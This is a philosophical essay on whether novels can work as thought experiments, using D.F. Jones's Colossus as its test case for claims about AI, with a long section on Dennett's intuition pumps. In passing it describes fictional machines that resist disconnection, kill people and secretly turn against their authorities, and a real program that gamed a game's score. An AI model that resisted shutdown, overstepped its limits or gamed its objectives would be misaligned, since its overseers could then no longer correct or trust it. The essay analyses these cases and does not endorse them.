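Elgin agrees that displaying a feature doesn't show that anything else has it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet is wrong to distrust Mr Darcy, but no sensible reader concludes that women are generally wrong to distrust their suitors. The novel displays the grounds for her distrust and how they mislead her. Readers may then be quicker to notice such grounds in their own lives, but the novel doesn't show whether they are present in a particular real courtship.

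Elgin sometimes claims more for fiction than this account supports. In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), Betty Friedan argued that conventional middle-class marriage made many women miserable. Some critics doubted that it was so painful. Elgin says that Ibsen had answered them more than eighty years earlier, because the heroine of *A Doll's House* shows that a comfortable cage is still a cage. The play does show how a pampered wife could be trapped. But the critics were asking about actual wives, and Friedan's questionnaires to her former classmates and interviews with other women provided a kind of evidence that Ibsen's play could not.

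On Elgin's account, scientists test a result by keeping the feature they are interested in fixed, varying everything else and seeing whether the result recurs. Similarly, John Constable painted clouds in many formations, and viewers confirm his vision when they begin to see real clouds the same way. This suggests that *Colossus* should be tested against real AI systems. Other novels in which a machine with a mission resists its makers are a weaker test, because their writers may have taken the idea from *Colossus*.

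A display that fails the test can still be instructive. People who realise that real life lacks the clear heroes and villains of cowboy films learn something about how the films simplify. If real AI systems turned out to accept disconnection readily, comparing them with Colossus might show which of Jones's assumptions made Colossus resist it.

### Einstein's train and *The Forever War*

Wiltsche's *The Forever War* (2019) takes its title and test case from Joe Haldeman's 1974 novel about soldiers who travel at close to the speed of light. Haldeman had studied physics and fought in Vietnam. Wiltsche compares the novel with one of Einstein's thought experiments, since both make consequences of special relativity easier to grasp.

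Einstein imagined two flashes of light, one at each end of a moving train. Someone beside the track, halfway between them, sees both at the same moment and concludes that they happened together. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash, so its light reaches her first. She was also halfway between the flashes, and light has the same speed for every observer, so she rightly concludes that the front flash happened first. Whether two distant events are simultaneous therefore depends on how the observer is moving.

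The same result follows from the equations of relativity, but physics textbooks nearly always give the train first. Wiltsche thinks this is because students can manipulate the symbols correctly without knowing what they stand for. Picturing the two observers gives the symbols a meaning, and students who have grasped it can work out a new case, with cars instead of the train. Wiltsche calls this physical understanding.

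Haldeman's plot depends on another consequence of relativity, time dilation, which Wiltsche explains with an imaginary clock. A pulse of light bounces between two mirrors, one above the other, and each round trip is one tick. If the clock moves sideways at 86.6 per cent of the speed of light, the pulse follows a slanting path. It still travels along that path at the speed of light, so its vertical speed is √(1 − 0.866²) times the speed of light, or about half. Each tick therefore takes twice as long, and a traveller moving with the clock ages six months while a year passes on earth. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, the traveller ages just over 16 days per earth year.

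Haldeman tells readers what happens to his hero, William Mandella, without explaining any of this. Mandella ages less than two years on his first campaign, while ten pass on earth. Centuries later by the earth's calendar, the army sends him and Marygay Potter, the woman he loves and his last link to his own time, on separate missions. Even if both survived and set off for home minutes apart, one would probably arrive to find that the other had aged half a century or died.

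Readers who have said goodbye to someone at a station know a mild form of what Mandella feels. Haldeman helps them imagine how much worse such partings would be if relativity affected everyday life, and Wiltsche calls the result existential understanding. This kind of understanding requires a character with human feelings. A measuring device could replace the passenger on Einstein's train, but little would remain of the novel if an android without emotions replaced Mandella.

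By 1974 physicists had already measured the time dilation Haldeman uses, both in fast-moving particles and in atomic clocks aboard airliners. But his soldiers also cross the galaxy in an instant by flying into objects called collapsars, which he made up. He describes both in the same confident tone, and a reader who knows no physics can't tell from the book which is real.

Relativity supported *The Forever War*, but the science of 1966 offered *Colossus* no similar support. The closest equivalent would be the conditional claim, and Jones had no established theory of how machines with aims behave. Omohundro later argued for something like that claim, but his argument rests on assumptions about how people design machines, whereas physicists have measured time dilation. *Colossus* can still give readers existential understanding of life under such a machine. Forbin, for example, needs an excuse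 to talk to a colleague in private. Whether anyone will ever have to live that way is a separate question.

### What *Colossus* displays

One feature readers may find in the novel is an instruction followed literally but against its purpose. The builders wanted a machine that would keep the peace so that people would be safe. Colossus and Guardian prevent war between their governments by ruling both, and they kill thousands of people in the process. This outcome arguably fits the instruction to keep the peace, though it is not what anyone meant.

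The fit is imperfect. It's hard to think of an order to defend a country that a machine could obey by destroying Los Angeles, so a reader could reasonably call that disobedience. Elgin allows a work several correct interpretations and accepts that people agree about art much less than about science. The choice of interpretation matters in practice here, because someone worried about literal obedience will want clearer instructions, while someone worried about disobedience will want stronger controls.

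Control that cannot be taken back is easier to find, and Jones displays it in two forms. The engineers seal Colossus in a mountain so that nobody can reach it. Cutting the link between the machines works, but the missiles force the two leaders to restore it. A reader who assumed that an off switch solves the problem can learn to ask both whether people could use it and whether they could accept the consequences. Elgin finds finer distinctions of this kind in the *Pietà* and *Guernica*.

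Readers can use these patterns to notice similar cases. A hospital that must treat patients within four hours of arrival might keep ambulances waiting outside so that the four hours don't start. A company might move its payroll to a new system and then dismiss everyone who knew how to run the old one. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that they had trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than it could have by finishing the race. The program followed its instruction literally, but its makers could stop it at any time, and it had no means to resist.

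New categories can also mislead. Doctors once saw weak joints, curved spines and blurred vision in some tall, thin heart patients as separate complaints. They now recognise them as signs of Marfan's syndrome, which is a good grouping because a single genetic fault causes them all. A program that freezes and ignores the off button looks a little like Colossus, so readers with the novel fresh in their minds may group the two together, even though an ordinary bug doesn't involve having an aim.

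### Much for understanding, little for likelihood

Elgin's account gives *Colossus* more credit for improving understanding than the other accounts do, at least for readers who go on to apply its distinctions to real cases. Things other than novels can also improve understanding in this way. Briesen observes that the staggering of an exhausted marathon runner can display the fragility of the human body as well as a dance can. A history of a real project that nobody could stop might display the same features as *Colossus*, with the advantage that the events happened.

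The possibility claim gets some support. Elgin thinks Pierre Bezukhov, in Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, shows that someone can sincerely resolve to reform and still behave no better, contrary to what people might assume. *Colossus* similarly counters the assumption that an obedient machine must be safe. Pierre convinces readers largely because most of them know somebody like him. The boat-racing program similarly supports one element of *Colossus*, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a machine with the rest.

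The novel helps with the conditional claim mainly by describing what to test. It shows what resistance might look like, including resistance that leaves the switch working but makes using it too harmful. It can't show that an AI with an overriding aim and the means to resist would behave this way.

The novel gives almost no support to the likelihood claim, though readers can easily think it gives more. Suppose twenty cases of harmful literal obedience reach the news each year, and a reader noticed two of them before reading *Colossus* and notices ten afterwards. The problem will seem five times as common to that reader, although the number of cases is the same. To find out how common it is, researchers would have to choose AI systems without regard to whether they fit the pattern and count how many do. The novel might help them decide what counts as fitting it.

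## Whether a novel is a thought experiment at all

Elgin argues in two steps, first from laboratory experiments to thought experiments, then from thought experiments to fiction. Many philosophers who accept the first step reject the second. Their dispute involves three claims that are easy to confuse. The strongest is that a novel is a thought experiment. A weaker one is that a novel can contain a thought experiment. The weakest is that a philosopher can use a novel as material for a thought experiment. Someone could accept the weakest claim about *Colossus* and still deny that Jones performed a thought experiment by writing it.

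### Who claims what

Elgin defends the strongest claim for fiction in general, while others defend it only for some books. Peter Swirski, in *Of Literature and Knowledge* (2007), attributes much of what fiction teaches to the thought experiments it generates, but he says that historical novels teach history just as historians do. David Davies, in *Thought Experiments and Fictional Narratives*, suggests that some novels, such as *1984* and *Brave New World*, are very elaborate thought experiments. Orwell and Huxley plausibly wanted readers to conclude that certain societies would turn out as the novels describe. Vidmar, in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, discusses both views and thinks that science fiction fits the comparison best, because its readers must imagine something they know to be untrue. Readers of *Colossus* clearly have to do this.

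Nenad Miščević denied that novels are thought experiments in the proper sense. He placed them in a broader category, which he called "Imaginative Enactments in Thought". Davies, in *Miščević On Thought Experiments*, replies that some novels qualify as thought experiments by Miščević's own definition. Miščević answered his critics at a conference in Dubrovnik in April 2022. He has since died, apparently without writing his answers down, according to the introduction to the *Book Symposium on Nenad Miščević, Thought Experiments, Springer 2022*.

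Hardly anyone disputes that novels can contain thought experiments. *Thought Experiments & Literary Learning* (McComb 2020) gives an example from Dostoevsky's *Demons*, in which a character called Kirillov asks the narrator to imagine a stone the size of a big house hanging over his head. It obviously wouldn't hurt if it fell on him, since he would die at once, but Kirillov says that anyone who really stood there, even the best doctor or scientist, would be very afraid of the pain. The case takes a few lines, makes a definite point about fear, and would work just as well outside the novel. Noël Carroll, an American philosopher of art, makes the similar but looser claim that works of fiction, or parts of them, are comparable to philosophers' thought experiments and counterexamples. One of his examples is *The Third Man*, in which a man learns that his old friend has been selling diluted penicillin.

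Roy Sorensen holds that fiction can at least be read as a thought experiment. According to Brown and Stuart's bibliography, he argues in *Thought Experiments* (1992) that thought experiments are simply experiments that nobody has performed. On this view, *Colossus* would describe one such experiment.

Davies noticed that sceptics doubt thought experiments can teach us about the world because they are fictions, while defenders of the novel say fictions can teach us about it because they are thought experiments. Neither argument is enough, because what matters is how a particular imagined case supports its conclusion. Lucretius's spear is clearly a thought experiment, but it misled people for centuries, so showing that *Colossus* is a thought experiment would not show that it is a good one.

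### Banality, evidence and argument

Literary cognitivism is the view that literature can give knowledge or understanding of the real world. Carroll, who defends the view, distinguishes three objections to it, which *Engaging with Works of Fiction* lists as the banality, no-evidence and no-argument arguments.

Jerome Stolnitz argued in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992) that what art teaches is banal. When readers try to state what a novel taught them, the result tends to be either too specific to matter or too general to be new. For *Colossus*, the specific version might be that a computer in the Rocky Mountains would fire a missile to get its link restored. The general version is that people shouldn't give away power they can't take back, which is also a moral of *King Lear*. The conditional claim falls between these two. It isn't banal, because it covers more than Jones's plot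 and people can reasonably disagree about it. But it needs support, which leads to the second objection.

A novelist may invent anything, so the events in a novel are not evidence. In *Literary Cognitivism*, Harold discusses William Styron's *The Confessions of Nat Turner* (1967), a novel about an 1831 slave rebellion in Virginia. Styron did careful research, but few facts about Turner's life survive, and Styron made up a good deal. A reader can't tell which parts are true without consulting historians, and then the evidence comes from the historians rather than the novel.

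The third objection is that novels don't give arguments for the beliefs they suggest. Plumer (2010), in *Novels As Arguments*, replies that some novels, taken as wholes, have the structure of a transcendental argument, which starts from something we accept and concludes whatever must be true for it to be possible. For a novel, the argument might be that the story is believable, that it could be believable only if people really behave as its characters do, and that people therefore do behave that way. The second premise is doubtful, because people find plenty of false things believable. In another paper, Plumer argues that a novel can contain an argument from a supposed premise to its consequences, but only "with much qualification". The five-premise argument about Colossus has this form, but a reader has to assemble it from the novel.

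Carroll and Peter Kivy, another philosopher of art, both answer that the support comes from the reader. For Carroll, a story brings out memories and intuitions that readers already have and organises them in support of a conclusion. Kivy thinks that a novel can offer a "live hypothesis", one that strikes the reader as a real candidate for belief. Readers then test it against their own experience and what other people tell them. Kivy counts this testing as part of reading, both before they finish the book and for days or weeks afterwards.

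Vidmar adds that hypotheses have value even if they never become knowledge, so literary works can be valuable even when they contradict each other. In Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, Isabel stays with a cruel husband out of duty, while in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Nora leaves her husband. Together, the two works don't settle whether a wife should stay, but they give readers two possibilities to think about.

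This is a good defence of *Colossus*, though it concedes most of the no-evidence objection. A reader might finish the book and spend the next fortnight finding out how companies test whether their AI systems accept being switched off. The reader would then have some evidence about real machines. Kivy could count that research as part of the reading, but the evidence would still come from the tests.

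### Different ways of reading

In 2016 the philosopher David Egan accepted that people can use literature in thought experiments, but denied that literary works are thought experiments or that comparing the two shows how we learn from literature. He drew three contrasts between them.

People use thought experiments to make arguments, so someone who retells the story of Galileo's falling stones without reaching a conclusion has left out the point. But a reader can enjoy *Pride and Prejudice* and conclude nothing from it without having misread it.

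We also read thought experiments as simple allegories, in which each element stands for something more general, as Galileo's large stone stands for any heavy body. But a novel's concrete details get much of their meaning from one another. It would be hard to say, for example, what Forbin's twelve years on the project stand for.

Egan's third contrast is that we criticise novels and thought experiments in different terms. A critic may complain that a novel's characters are wooden, but nobody criticises Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones for poor characterisation.

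These contrasts make it hard to maintain that novels simply are thought experiments, but someone can still read the same book as both. McComb worries that philosophers who do so may end up explaining how we learn from a thought experiment we have made out of the novel, not how we learn from literature. That is a serious problem for a theory of literature. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether anything in *Colossus* supports a claim about AI, since support is useful whether it comes from the novel or from a thought experiment made out of it.

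### Too many variables

Borstner and Todorović argue that novels are more like untamed nature than like experiments. An experiment works by removing whatever might confuse the result, and a novel is full of such things. They cite evidence that irrelevant details sway people's verdicts even on short philosophical cases, and they expect a novel's victims, motives and emotive language to sway them far more. They therefore think that anyone who finds a thought experiment in a novel should extract it and examine it separately.

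They demonstrate this with Ursula Le Guin's "The Matter of Seggri", which is set on a planet with sixteen women for every man. The women do the work and hold the knowledge and power, while the men live in castles and compete in games. Women pay the winners for sex or to father children. When a visitor asks why a clever man can't study, she is told that learning weakens a man's honour and makes his muscles flabby. After a reform lets men leave the castles, the managers of a pottery can't agree to hire them because of worries that their hormones would make them unreliable.

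Borstner and Todorović reduce the novel to a paragraph. They ask readers to imagine a world where women give bad reasons for keeping men out of schools and jobs, and then ask why people accepted the same reasons for excluding women. Their paragraph leaves out a man in the novel who is abused and eventually escapes. His suffering makes readers take his side, but Borstner and Todorović consider this a rhetorical effect that adds nothing to the argument.

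They are right about that argument, which depends only on comparing two sets of excuses and would work even if no such society could exist. But their paragraph also keeps Le Guin's assumption that the shortage of men "leads to" women having all the power. Another writer could have made the men so precious that they ruled. Le Guin chose what the society would be like, and shortening the story doesn't support her choice.

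Their second example makes a better case for shortening, because the vivid language of the original hides a mistake that is easy to see in the short version. In a satire on vegetarians, Le Guin suggests that plants suffer too, and describes people slashing, boiling and chewing them alive. Without that language, the question is whether it would be pointless to stop killing animals for food if plants could feel pain as animals do. It wouldn't, because farm animals eat far more plants than people would need to eat instead of meat.

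Borstner and Todorović don't think extraction rescues literary cognitivism, partly because of an anonymous reviewer's objection. The reviewer argued that readers who know which details to leave out seem to know the lesson already, so they have no need to extract it. The objection goes too far, because someone can tell that a love affair has no bearing on how a computer behaves without knowing how the computer will behave. Le Guin's satire also shows that people can be surprised by what remains once the details are left out.

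### What the details might be for

De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same evidence. They say that if context affects our verdicts, this may be because context matters, and we should add details to see what difference they make. Short cases encourage readers to ignore everything except the puzzle. In a famous one, a scientist called Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers ask whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but few of them feel sorry for her, even though she has missed far more than colour.

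Their best example is an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. The last humans are fleeing in spaceships, and their enemies find them every 33 minutes. The leaders suspect that a passenger ship carrying 1,345 people is giving away the fleet's position. They destroy it, the pursuit stops, and 47,973 people survive. In outline, this resembles the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. But viewers also see exhausted leaders acting on a suspicion, and a president who afterwards keeps the ship's name on a piece of paper on her desk.

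The uncertainty bears directly on whether the leaders were right, and the usual trolley case removes it by guaranteeing the result. A careful philosopher could restore it in half a sentence. The president's guilt is harder to summarise, and it helps viewers appreciate how terrible such a choice is even when it is justified. De Smedt and De Cruz are persuasive about questions like this, where the reader has to judge how much something matters. Emotional involvement helps much less in predicting what a machine would do. Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the philosophers they interviewed and a science fiction writer himself, says that people sometimes need to set such emotions aside.

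Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, argues that a scene from a novel can even show that something happens in real life, if its relevant parts match real conditions. Miranda Fricker used *To Kill a Mockingbird* to introduce testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes people believe a speaker less than they should. Harper Lee invented the trial, but not the jury's racial attitudes. Fisher also thinks novels have advantages over cases philosophers invent for a purpose, because those cases can leave out something vital. In the "ticking bomb" case, for example, torturing a suspect is the only way to find a bomb in time. The case assumes that torture will work, but torture is a poor way to get true information.

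*Colossus* meets Fisher's condition only in part. The rivalry between the superpowers was real in 1966, so the novel's governments can serve as an example of how such rivals behave. But no machine like Colossus existed, so there were no real conditions for Jones to match. Fisher adds that novels have the advantage of telling us what characters think, which avoids disputes about the minds of real people. This doesn't help with a machine, because what Jones says about its thoughts is true only of the machine he invented.

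### Plot as argument

Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, rejects the claim that novels are thought experiments but still thinks highly of fiction as a way of doing philosophy. The paper concentrates on what writers learn. A story often begins with a "what if?", as a philosophy paper does. The hero works towards one outcome and the villain towards another, much as a paper moves between arguments and objections. Everything the characters do should follow from motives the writer has already established. Tolkien, for example, couldn't introduce Gandalf just when someone had to fight the Balrog, so he sent the wizard along from the start. A storyteller has to motivate the starting point but, unlike a philosopher, doesn't have to justify it.

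Jones does well by this standard. The opening chapter prepares for the machine's later power by explaining why nobody will be able to stop it. But a well-motivated plot only explains why Colossus, as Jones describes it, acts as it does. Uckelman answers this worry by arguing that human nature stays the same in invented worlds, so what a writer discovers about invented people also holds for real ones. That may be true of Forbin and the President, but it doesn't apply to Colossus, which is a machine.

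Uckelman contrasts stories with a pattern that Sören Häggqvist proposed in 2009 for thought experiments that attack a theory. In slightly simplified form, it is:

1. Situation C is possible.
2. If theory T is true, then W would be true in C.
3. In C, W would be false.
4. Therefore T is false.

She finds this far too narrow for fiction, since few stories set out to refute anything, but it still helps show what *Colossus* could prove. Let T be the theory that a machine built only to defend people can't harm them, C the situation in which a government puts such a machine in control of its missiles with no off switch, and W the claim that the people stay unharmed. In Jones's story, W is false. But step 3 is a stronger claim, about what *would* happen, and the story shows at most what *might*.

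T guarantees that people would be safe, so showing that they might not be is enough to refute it. A reader who accepts that Jones's story could really happen therefore has a sound argument for the possibility claim, but the conditional claim requires showing what would happen.

### *Colossus* in one paragraph

Here is a thought experiment that a reader could extract from the novel:

> A government builds a computer whose only aim is to prevent war. It gives the computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it in a mountain where nobody can reach it. The computer can work out what people are likely to do. Its builders change their minds and secretly begin to disable the missiles so that they can disconnect it. The computer finds out. What does it do?

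Someone more interested in deterrence than in machines would write a different paragraph, and Borstner and Todorović accept that one work can yield several, even incompatible ones. This version leaves out nearly everything that makes the book enjoyable. We can test whether it also leaves out evidence by changing each missing detail and asking whether a sensible reader's expectations about the real world should change too.

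| What the paragraph leaves out | What it does for readers | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| The White House scene | Lets them compare the officials with people they have known | Some evidence, but only about institutions |
| Guardian | Suggests that rival machines might join forces | A hypothesis |
| The attempt to cut the link | Suggests that people may be able to use a switch but unable to bear the result | A hypothesis |
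| Forbin and Cleo Markham | Makes them care what happens to Forbin | A distraction |
| The destruction of Los Angeles | Shows how much a failure could cost | A distraction from how likely failure is |
| The prediction that Forbin will love Colossus | Encourages them to picture a human tyrant | A distraction |
| What the machine does next | Answers the question for them | A distraction |

Two of the novel's most interesting details add hypotheses, rather than the distractions critics would expect or the evidence defenders would. A good extractor would write these hypotheses down separately before discarding the rest.

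The Los Angeles entry is the most debatable. De Smedt and De Cruz could fairly say that the one-paragraph version makes it too easy to discuss the end of a city calmly. Someone deciding how cautious to be needs to consider both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and the novel helps with the second. But readers can mistake their horror at the disaster for evidence that it is likely.

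Readers can test their own expectations only if they form them before they read Jones's answer. That is the reason for the last row, which may seem strange because the ending is what most people remember.

### Who decides what happens

*Two cultures but one epistemology* argues that thought experiments and novels differ mainly in how far their starting conditions determine the outcome. In a good thought experiment, the outcome follows from the stated conditions and some general principles, however much description surrounds it. The opening of a novel limits what can happen later but doesn't settle it, because characters make choices and accidents occur. Einstein imagined chasing a beam of light and worked out what the theories of his day implied, but nobody could say what story Kafka would have written from the same idea.

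*Colossus* is a mixture of the two. If all five premises of the argument about disconnection hold, resistance follows, and Jones couldn't have changed that without dropping a premise. But he could decide everything the premises leave open, such as whether the machine would discover the sabotage in time and how many people would die. He also chose the premises, as an experimenter chooses the starting conditions. But an experimenter has to accept the result, even when it refutes a favoured theory, while Jones could revise any result he didn't like.

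Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, published in the same year as *Colossus*, shows how easily a novelist can use this freedom. De Smedt and De Cruz praise it for showing in detail how a society without laws could function. On Heinlein's Moon, a murder victim's friends kill the murderer, and the narrator says this is rare. Heinlein decided that these killings would not start feuds, though a critic of anarchism would expect them to. The novel also has a powerful computer that secretly turns against the authorities it works for, and most readers are delighted because it helps the colonists win their freedom.

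Novelists can't write just anything if they want readers to believe them. *Two cultures but one epistemology* compares this constraint to replication in science, where other laboratories repeat an experiment and reject a surprising result if they can't reproduce it. In *Crime and Punishment*, Sonya responds to a murderer's confession by embracing him and promising never to leave him. According to the paper, such behaviour would have been inconceivable in fiction before Dostoevsky, but later novels were full of similarly contradictory people. The comparison is weak at the crucial point, because a novelist who admires Sonya can always write another character like her, whereas a laboratory that copies another's method may still get a different result.

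The paper's author is more open about a second weakness. The author trusts *Middlemarch* more than *Wuthering Heights* as a guide to English country life, but admits to having done no historical research and to judging partly by George Eliot's steadier tone. Readers who don't know a subject may find a novel plausible mainly because of its style.

An informed reader is a better check. A naval officer might not believe a story's account of how orders travel, and an engineer might ask how a sealed computer could notice that someone had tampered with a warhead. Such readers can rule out endings that conflict with what they know, but they can't tell which of the remaining endings is true. If an engineer finds it equally believable that the machine would resist, let itself be disconnected, ask for new instructions or break down, they would accept any of these endings, including the one Jones chose.

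Davies says that learning from fiction in this way depends more on the reader's reliability than on the author's. This seems right, and it limits what a novel can add. If a researcher who tests AI systems finds Colossus's resistance realistic, other people have reason to take it seriously because of what the researcher knows about AI systems. They could learn more of that by asking the researcher directly.

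## Dennett: how a vivid case can produce a verdict it has not earned

The way someone tells a case can push readers towards one answer without their noticing, even when they answer the one-paragraph question about *Colossus* before they see Jones's ending. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), a philosopher at Tufts University, thought this happened often in philosophy. He called a thought experiment an "intuition pump" if it was designed to produce an intuition, a judgement people make without consciously reasoning their way to it, rather than to prove a conclusion. Dennett invented many such cases, and he also looked for ways to tell when a case makes people feel sure without giving them a good reason.

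### A name for the Chinese Room

Dennett coined the term in reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined himself in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes, which are excellent answers. He doesn't understand a word, yet he has done what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He was arguing against strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.

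In *The milk of human intentionality* (1980), Dennett replied to Searle that an intuition pump is usually a "persuader or pedagogical tool", which an author uses to win others over to a view the author already holds. He said he loved using intuition pumps, but that Searle's worked by presenting the case misleadingly. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, he added that philosophers often abuse them, "though seldom deliberately" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

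Dennett later put more weight on the good examples. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* notes that in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) he recommended intuition pumps for research as well as persuasion, and thought only a few were "downright deceptive". Brockman (1996), in *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, records his view that Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon are stories rather than sound arguments, and that such stories are philosophy's real legacy because they shape how people think about a problem. But in Big Think's *Daniel Dennett Dissects a Bad Thought Experiment*, he warned that attractive presentation can also help a bad idea, citing a thought experiment about free will based on the science-fiction film *The Boys from Brazil*.

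One of Dennett's better intuition pumps concerns a small girl who says "Daddy is a doctor". She may know that a doctor is not a butcher, but not that some people only pretend to be doctors. Most people will say that she partly understands her sentence and will understand it better as she grows up, so understanding comes in degrees. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* points out that this verdict hardly depends on the details. It stays the same if her father is an actuary, or if the speaker is an adult who knows little about the job.

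### Turning the knobs

Dennett took his main test from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, with whom he edited *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter advised treating an intuition pump as a tool with many settings and said to "turn all the knobs". You change one detail at a time and see whether the verdict changes. If it changes when you alter a detail that ought to be irrelevant, that detail was probably producing the original verdict. The test requires some judgement, because you have to decide which details are relevant and so should change the verdict.

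Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five knobs on the Chinese Room: what the system is made of, how accurately it computes, how big it is, who is inside and how fast they work. Searle and Dennett quarrelled over the size. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man who knows no Chinese could somehow understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". Hofstadter misquoted this as "a few slips of paper", and Searle protested that he had always meant a very large number. In their 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett apologised for the mistake but asked readers to imagine the man combined with the Library of Congress and all its staff. It is much less obvious that a system of that size can't understand Chinese when the man alone can't. Dennett later remarked that if such a small change in wording could decide whether the thought experiment works, anyone relying on it ought to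 know that.

Speed matters in a similar way. A man who carried out one instruction a second would need nearly 32 years to carry out a billion, and a good answer might take many billions. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) compares two machines running the same program, one of which is a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. A reply that takes the fast machine a second takes the slow one eleven and a half days. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the real world, and Dennett thinks that coping with events as they happen is a large part of intelligence. Readers who picture Searle shuffling his papers are picturing a system far too slow to do that.

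Searle answered that the system's size and speed don't affect his argument. If the man memorised all the rules and worked outdoors, Searle argued, everything in the system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But readers then have to imagine someone who has memorised a library, which is no easier than imagining the library. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, makes the modest reply that if you have no idea whether such a complex system would understand, you have already stopped finding Searle's verdict obvious. That seems right, but it doesn't show that computers understand anything. Searle also has a separate argument that following rules about the shapes of symbols can't give the symbols a meaning, though it has to persuade people without help from the picture of a man in a room. Computers can now hold long conversations in Chinese, but this doesn't settle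 the dispute, because Searle assumed from the start that they could.

### Mary and the blue banana

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, also has a detail that can be varied, but it is easier to miss. Jackson supposed that Mary knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she sees a red tomato for the first time, most people say she learns what red looks like. If she does, then some facts are not physical facts, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

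Dennett gave the story another ending, which Johann (2010) quotes. Mary's captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She tells them straight away that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. Dennett argues that someone who knew everything physical about colour vision would already have worked out how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system.

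The knob here is how much Mary knows. Jackson set it to "everything", but nobody can imagine knowing everything about colour vision. Readers instead imagine that she knows a great deal, perhaps as much as today's scientists, and a person who knew only that much probably would learn something from seeing the tomato.

Jackson's and Dennett's versions form a conflicting pair, in Norton's sense, though the Stanford Encyclopedia observes that people resist Dennett's conclusion more. They have some reason to, because Mary might identify the colour from her own reactions and still be finding out what blue looks like. The banana case therefore doesn't prove physicalism, but it does show that readers were too sure about the tomato. Williams and Barwich explain that Dennett agreed with his critics about how conscious experience seems to us, but disagreed about what theory to build on that.

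### Two more tests, and a gap

Dennett also thought that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. He saw no point in asking whether an animal born to a cow would be a shark if it matched a shark atom for atom. Galileo departed from reality only slightly when he ignored friction, because a hard ball on a polished slope behaves almost as he imagined.

His other test is whether the verdict helps predict or explain anything else. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that there is a "Hard Problem" of explaining why brain processes come with any experience at all. Dennett admitted that he couldn't prove there was no such problem and that the intuition behind it was powerful. But he distrusted the intuition because it made no striking new predictions and explained nothing else that was puzzling.

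A verdict that fails a test may still be useful, because people can then look for the faulty assumptions behind it. It is less clear what a verdict gains by passing. Bookforum's *This Is Your Brain, On* fairly complains that the 2013 book gives little attention to whether thought experiments are a source of knowledge. Lucretius's argument about the edge of the universe works just as well with an arrow or an outstretched arm as with a spear. Anyone who tested the argument by varying these details before mathematicians had described finite spaces without edges would have become more confident of a conclusion that doesn't follow.

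### Science fiction and missing background

Kathleen Wilkes, the critic of Parfit's splitting people, thought philosophers should not vary some of these details at all. In 1988 she urged them to use "science fact rather than science fiction or fantasy", mainly because the laws of nature are connected. If people could split in two, many facts about cells, brains and bodies would also have to be different, and the storyteller doesn't say which. Wilkes thought the problem was worse for persons than for something like gold, because scientists can study the nature of gold to find out which missing details matter. She also ruled out thought experiments in which computers are persons.

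The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that physicists can learn a lot by asking what would have happened after the big bang if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. This is a good reply to a general ban on breaking the laws of nature in thought experiments. But physicists can calculate what follows from a different law of gravity. Wilkes's complaint still applies when neither the case nor what we already know gives us a similar way to work out what would follow.

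Dennett suspected that thought experiments rely on "folk concepts", the rough everyday ideas that science often overturns. The encyclopedia answers this with another of Galileo's cases. Below deck on a ship, people walk about, toss a ball and watch birds fly, but they cannot tell from anything they see whether the ship is in port or sailing over a smooth sea. The case uses only everyday concepts, yet it led to the principle, which Einstein kept, that the laws of nature are the same in both situations. Everyday concepts worked well there because Galileo's readers knew how balls and birds behave. A reader of *Colossus* who applies everyday ideas about ambition and revenge to a computer has no comparable experience of how such a computer would behave.

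The philosopher Elke Brendel also thinks that people can use intuitions properly. She takes an intuition to be an attitude to a claim that comes with a strong feeling of certainty. Some intuitions come from evolution, and others come from experts' training. Because the feeling of certainty can mislead people, Brendel says that the case has to be detailed enough in the respects that matter, and that it should be possible to restate the reasoning as an argument. *Colossus* meets the second condition better than the first. A reader can restate its reasoning about disconnection in five premises, but Jones gives few details of how the machine chooses what to do.

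Rowbottom, in *Intuitions in Science*, suggests that thought experiments are "argument pumps": imaginary situations that prompt people to construct arguments, which can differ from person to person. For example, some writers argue that Stevin's loop of chain around a wedge must stay still because perpetual motion is impossible. Rowbottom had been convinced without thinking about perpetual motion, because he had seen similar things stay still, like a coat on its peg. He thinks real experiments are argument pumps too, since scientists who accept the same result often argue about what it shows. But a real experiment also supplies a result to use as evidence. *Colossus* can prompt an argument about machines, but readers have to find support for the argument's premises elsewhere.

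### What Dennett did with HAL

*When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997) discusses the computer in Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a story much like *Colossus*. HAL runs a spaceship and kills four of its five astronauts before the survivor, Dave Bowman, disconnects its higher functions. Dennett asks what a computer would have to be like before we could blame it for murder. He doesn't use the killings as evidence that computers will kill people.

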